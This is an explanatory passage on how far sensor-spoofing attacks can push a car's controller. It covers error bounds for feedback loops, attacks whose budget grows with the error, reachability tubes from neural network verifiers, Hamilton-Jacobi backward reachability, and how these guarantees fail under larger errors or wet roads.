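| Share of past error kept | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2 m |
| 99% | 1.9 m | 7.9 m | 12.7 m | 20 m |
| 100% | 2 m | 10 m | 20 m | None |
| 105% | 2.5 m | 42 m | 522 m | None |

If 90% of the error carries over from each step to the next, the error always stays below 2 metres, because at that distance the loop removes 0.2 metres per step, which is the most the attacker can add. If 100% carries over, the error grows by 0.2 metres at every step.

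The bound covers persistent attacks because it allows for the worst possible error at every step. An attacker cannot exceed the error limit by pausing the attack or timing it carefully. The bound also covers an all-sensor attack if b includes the combined effect of every false reading.

The cruise controller has such a bound. If an attacker can shift the car's own speed reading by up to 1 m/s, no sequence of false readings can change the gap by more than 4 metres, which is the change that a constant 1 m/s offset eventually produces.

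A bounded error can still be unsafe. As noted earlier, a sideways error of 0.74 metres can take a car out of its lane on a motorway, so a 2-metre limit would be too loose. With ρ = 0.9, the attacker would have to be limited to adding at most 0.074 metres per step.

Percentage budgets complicate the calculation because an attack that widens the gap also increases its own budget. Suppose the gap would be 40 metres without an attack, the attacker can falsify the reading by 10%, and each step turns 5% of the error in the reading into position error. Then b starts at 0.2 metres. Each metre the attack adds to the gap lets the attacker falsify the reading by another 0.1 metres, which adds 0.005 metres of position error per step. The loop then effectively keeps 90.5% of past errors instead of 90%, and the limit rises from 2 to about 2.1 metres. If the loop originally kept 99.6%, the same effect would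 raise the share above 100% and remove the limit.

### Reachability analysis

Real cars have several interacting quantities, such as position, speed and heading, so a single ρ is rarely enough. Reachability analysis instead calculates the set of all states the car could reach. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to do this with software that bounds the output of neural networks. The software takes a set of possible starting states and calculates a simple set that is certain to contain every possible next state. Repeating this step gives a tube around all the paths the car could take. If the tube never touches an obstacle, no attack within the budget can cause a collision during the time the tube covers.

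Simplifying the calculated set of errors at each step can make a safe car look unsafe. Suppose a car's closed loop keeps 90% of the past error at each step, but each calculated set is 12% too wide. In the calculation, the loop then keeps 100.8% of the error, so the calculated tube grows without limit even though the real error stays below 2 metres. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often had large errors of this kind.

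Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, try to reduce this problem by working backwards from the collision. Let l(x) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in a collision, such as the distance to an obstacle. For each starting state, they calculate

V(x) = the smallest l that any permitted sequence of errors can cause before time T

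The system is safe until time T if V is positive. The method assumes that an opponent can change the sensor error at every moment within a fixed limit, so it covers persistent attacks.

For a simple controller, the calculation can be exact apart from numerical error, and it also gives the most damaging sequence of errors. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues calculate the range of commands that false readings could cause in each state, then assume the opponent can choose any command in that range, which is safe but pessimistic. They apply the method to a taxiing aircraft and a small rover, which have far fewer quantities to track than a car in traffic.

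### When the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees depend on the assumed error budget. If a linear controller faces errors twice as large as expected, its error bound doubles, from 2 to 4 metres in the example. A neural network may behave much less predictably, because it could switch from braking to accelerating just outside the certified range. Lin and colleagues point out that a designer can always choose a budget large enough to cover every error, but the analysis then becomes more conservative. Even a larger percentage budget does not cover phantom obstacles.

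The guarantees also depend on the model of the vehicle. If a wet road weakens the car's corrections so that the loop keeps 95% of past error instead of 90%, the limit doubles to 4 metres, even if the attack is unchanged. If heavy rain makes the car keep all of its past error, there is no limit.
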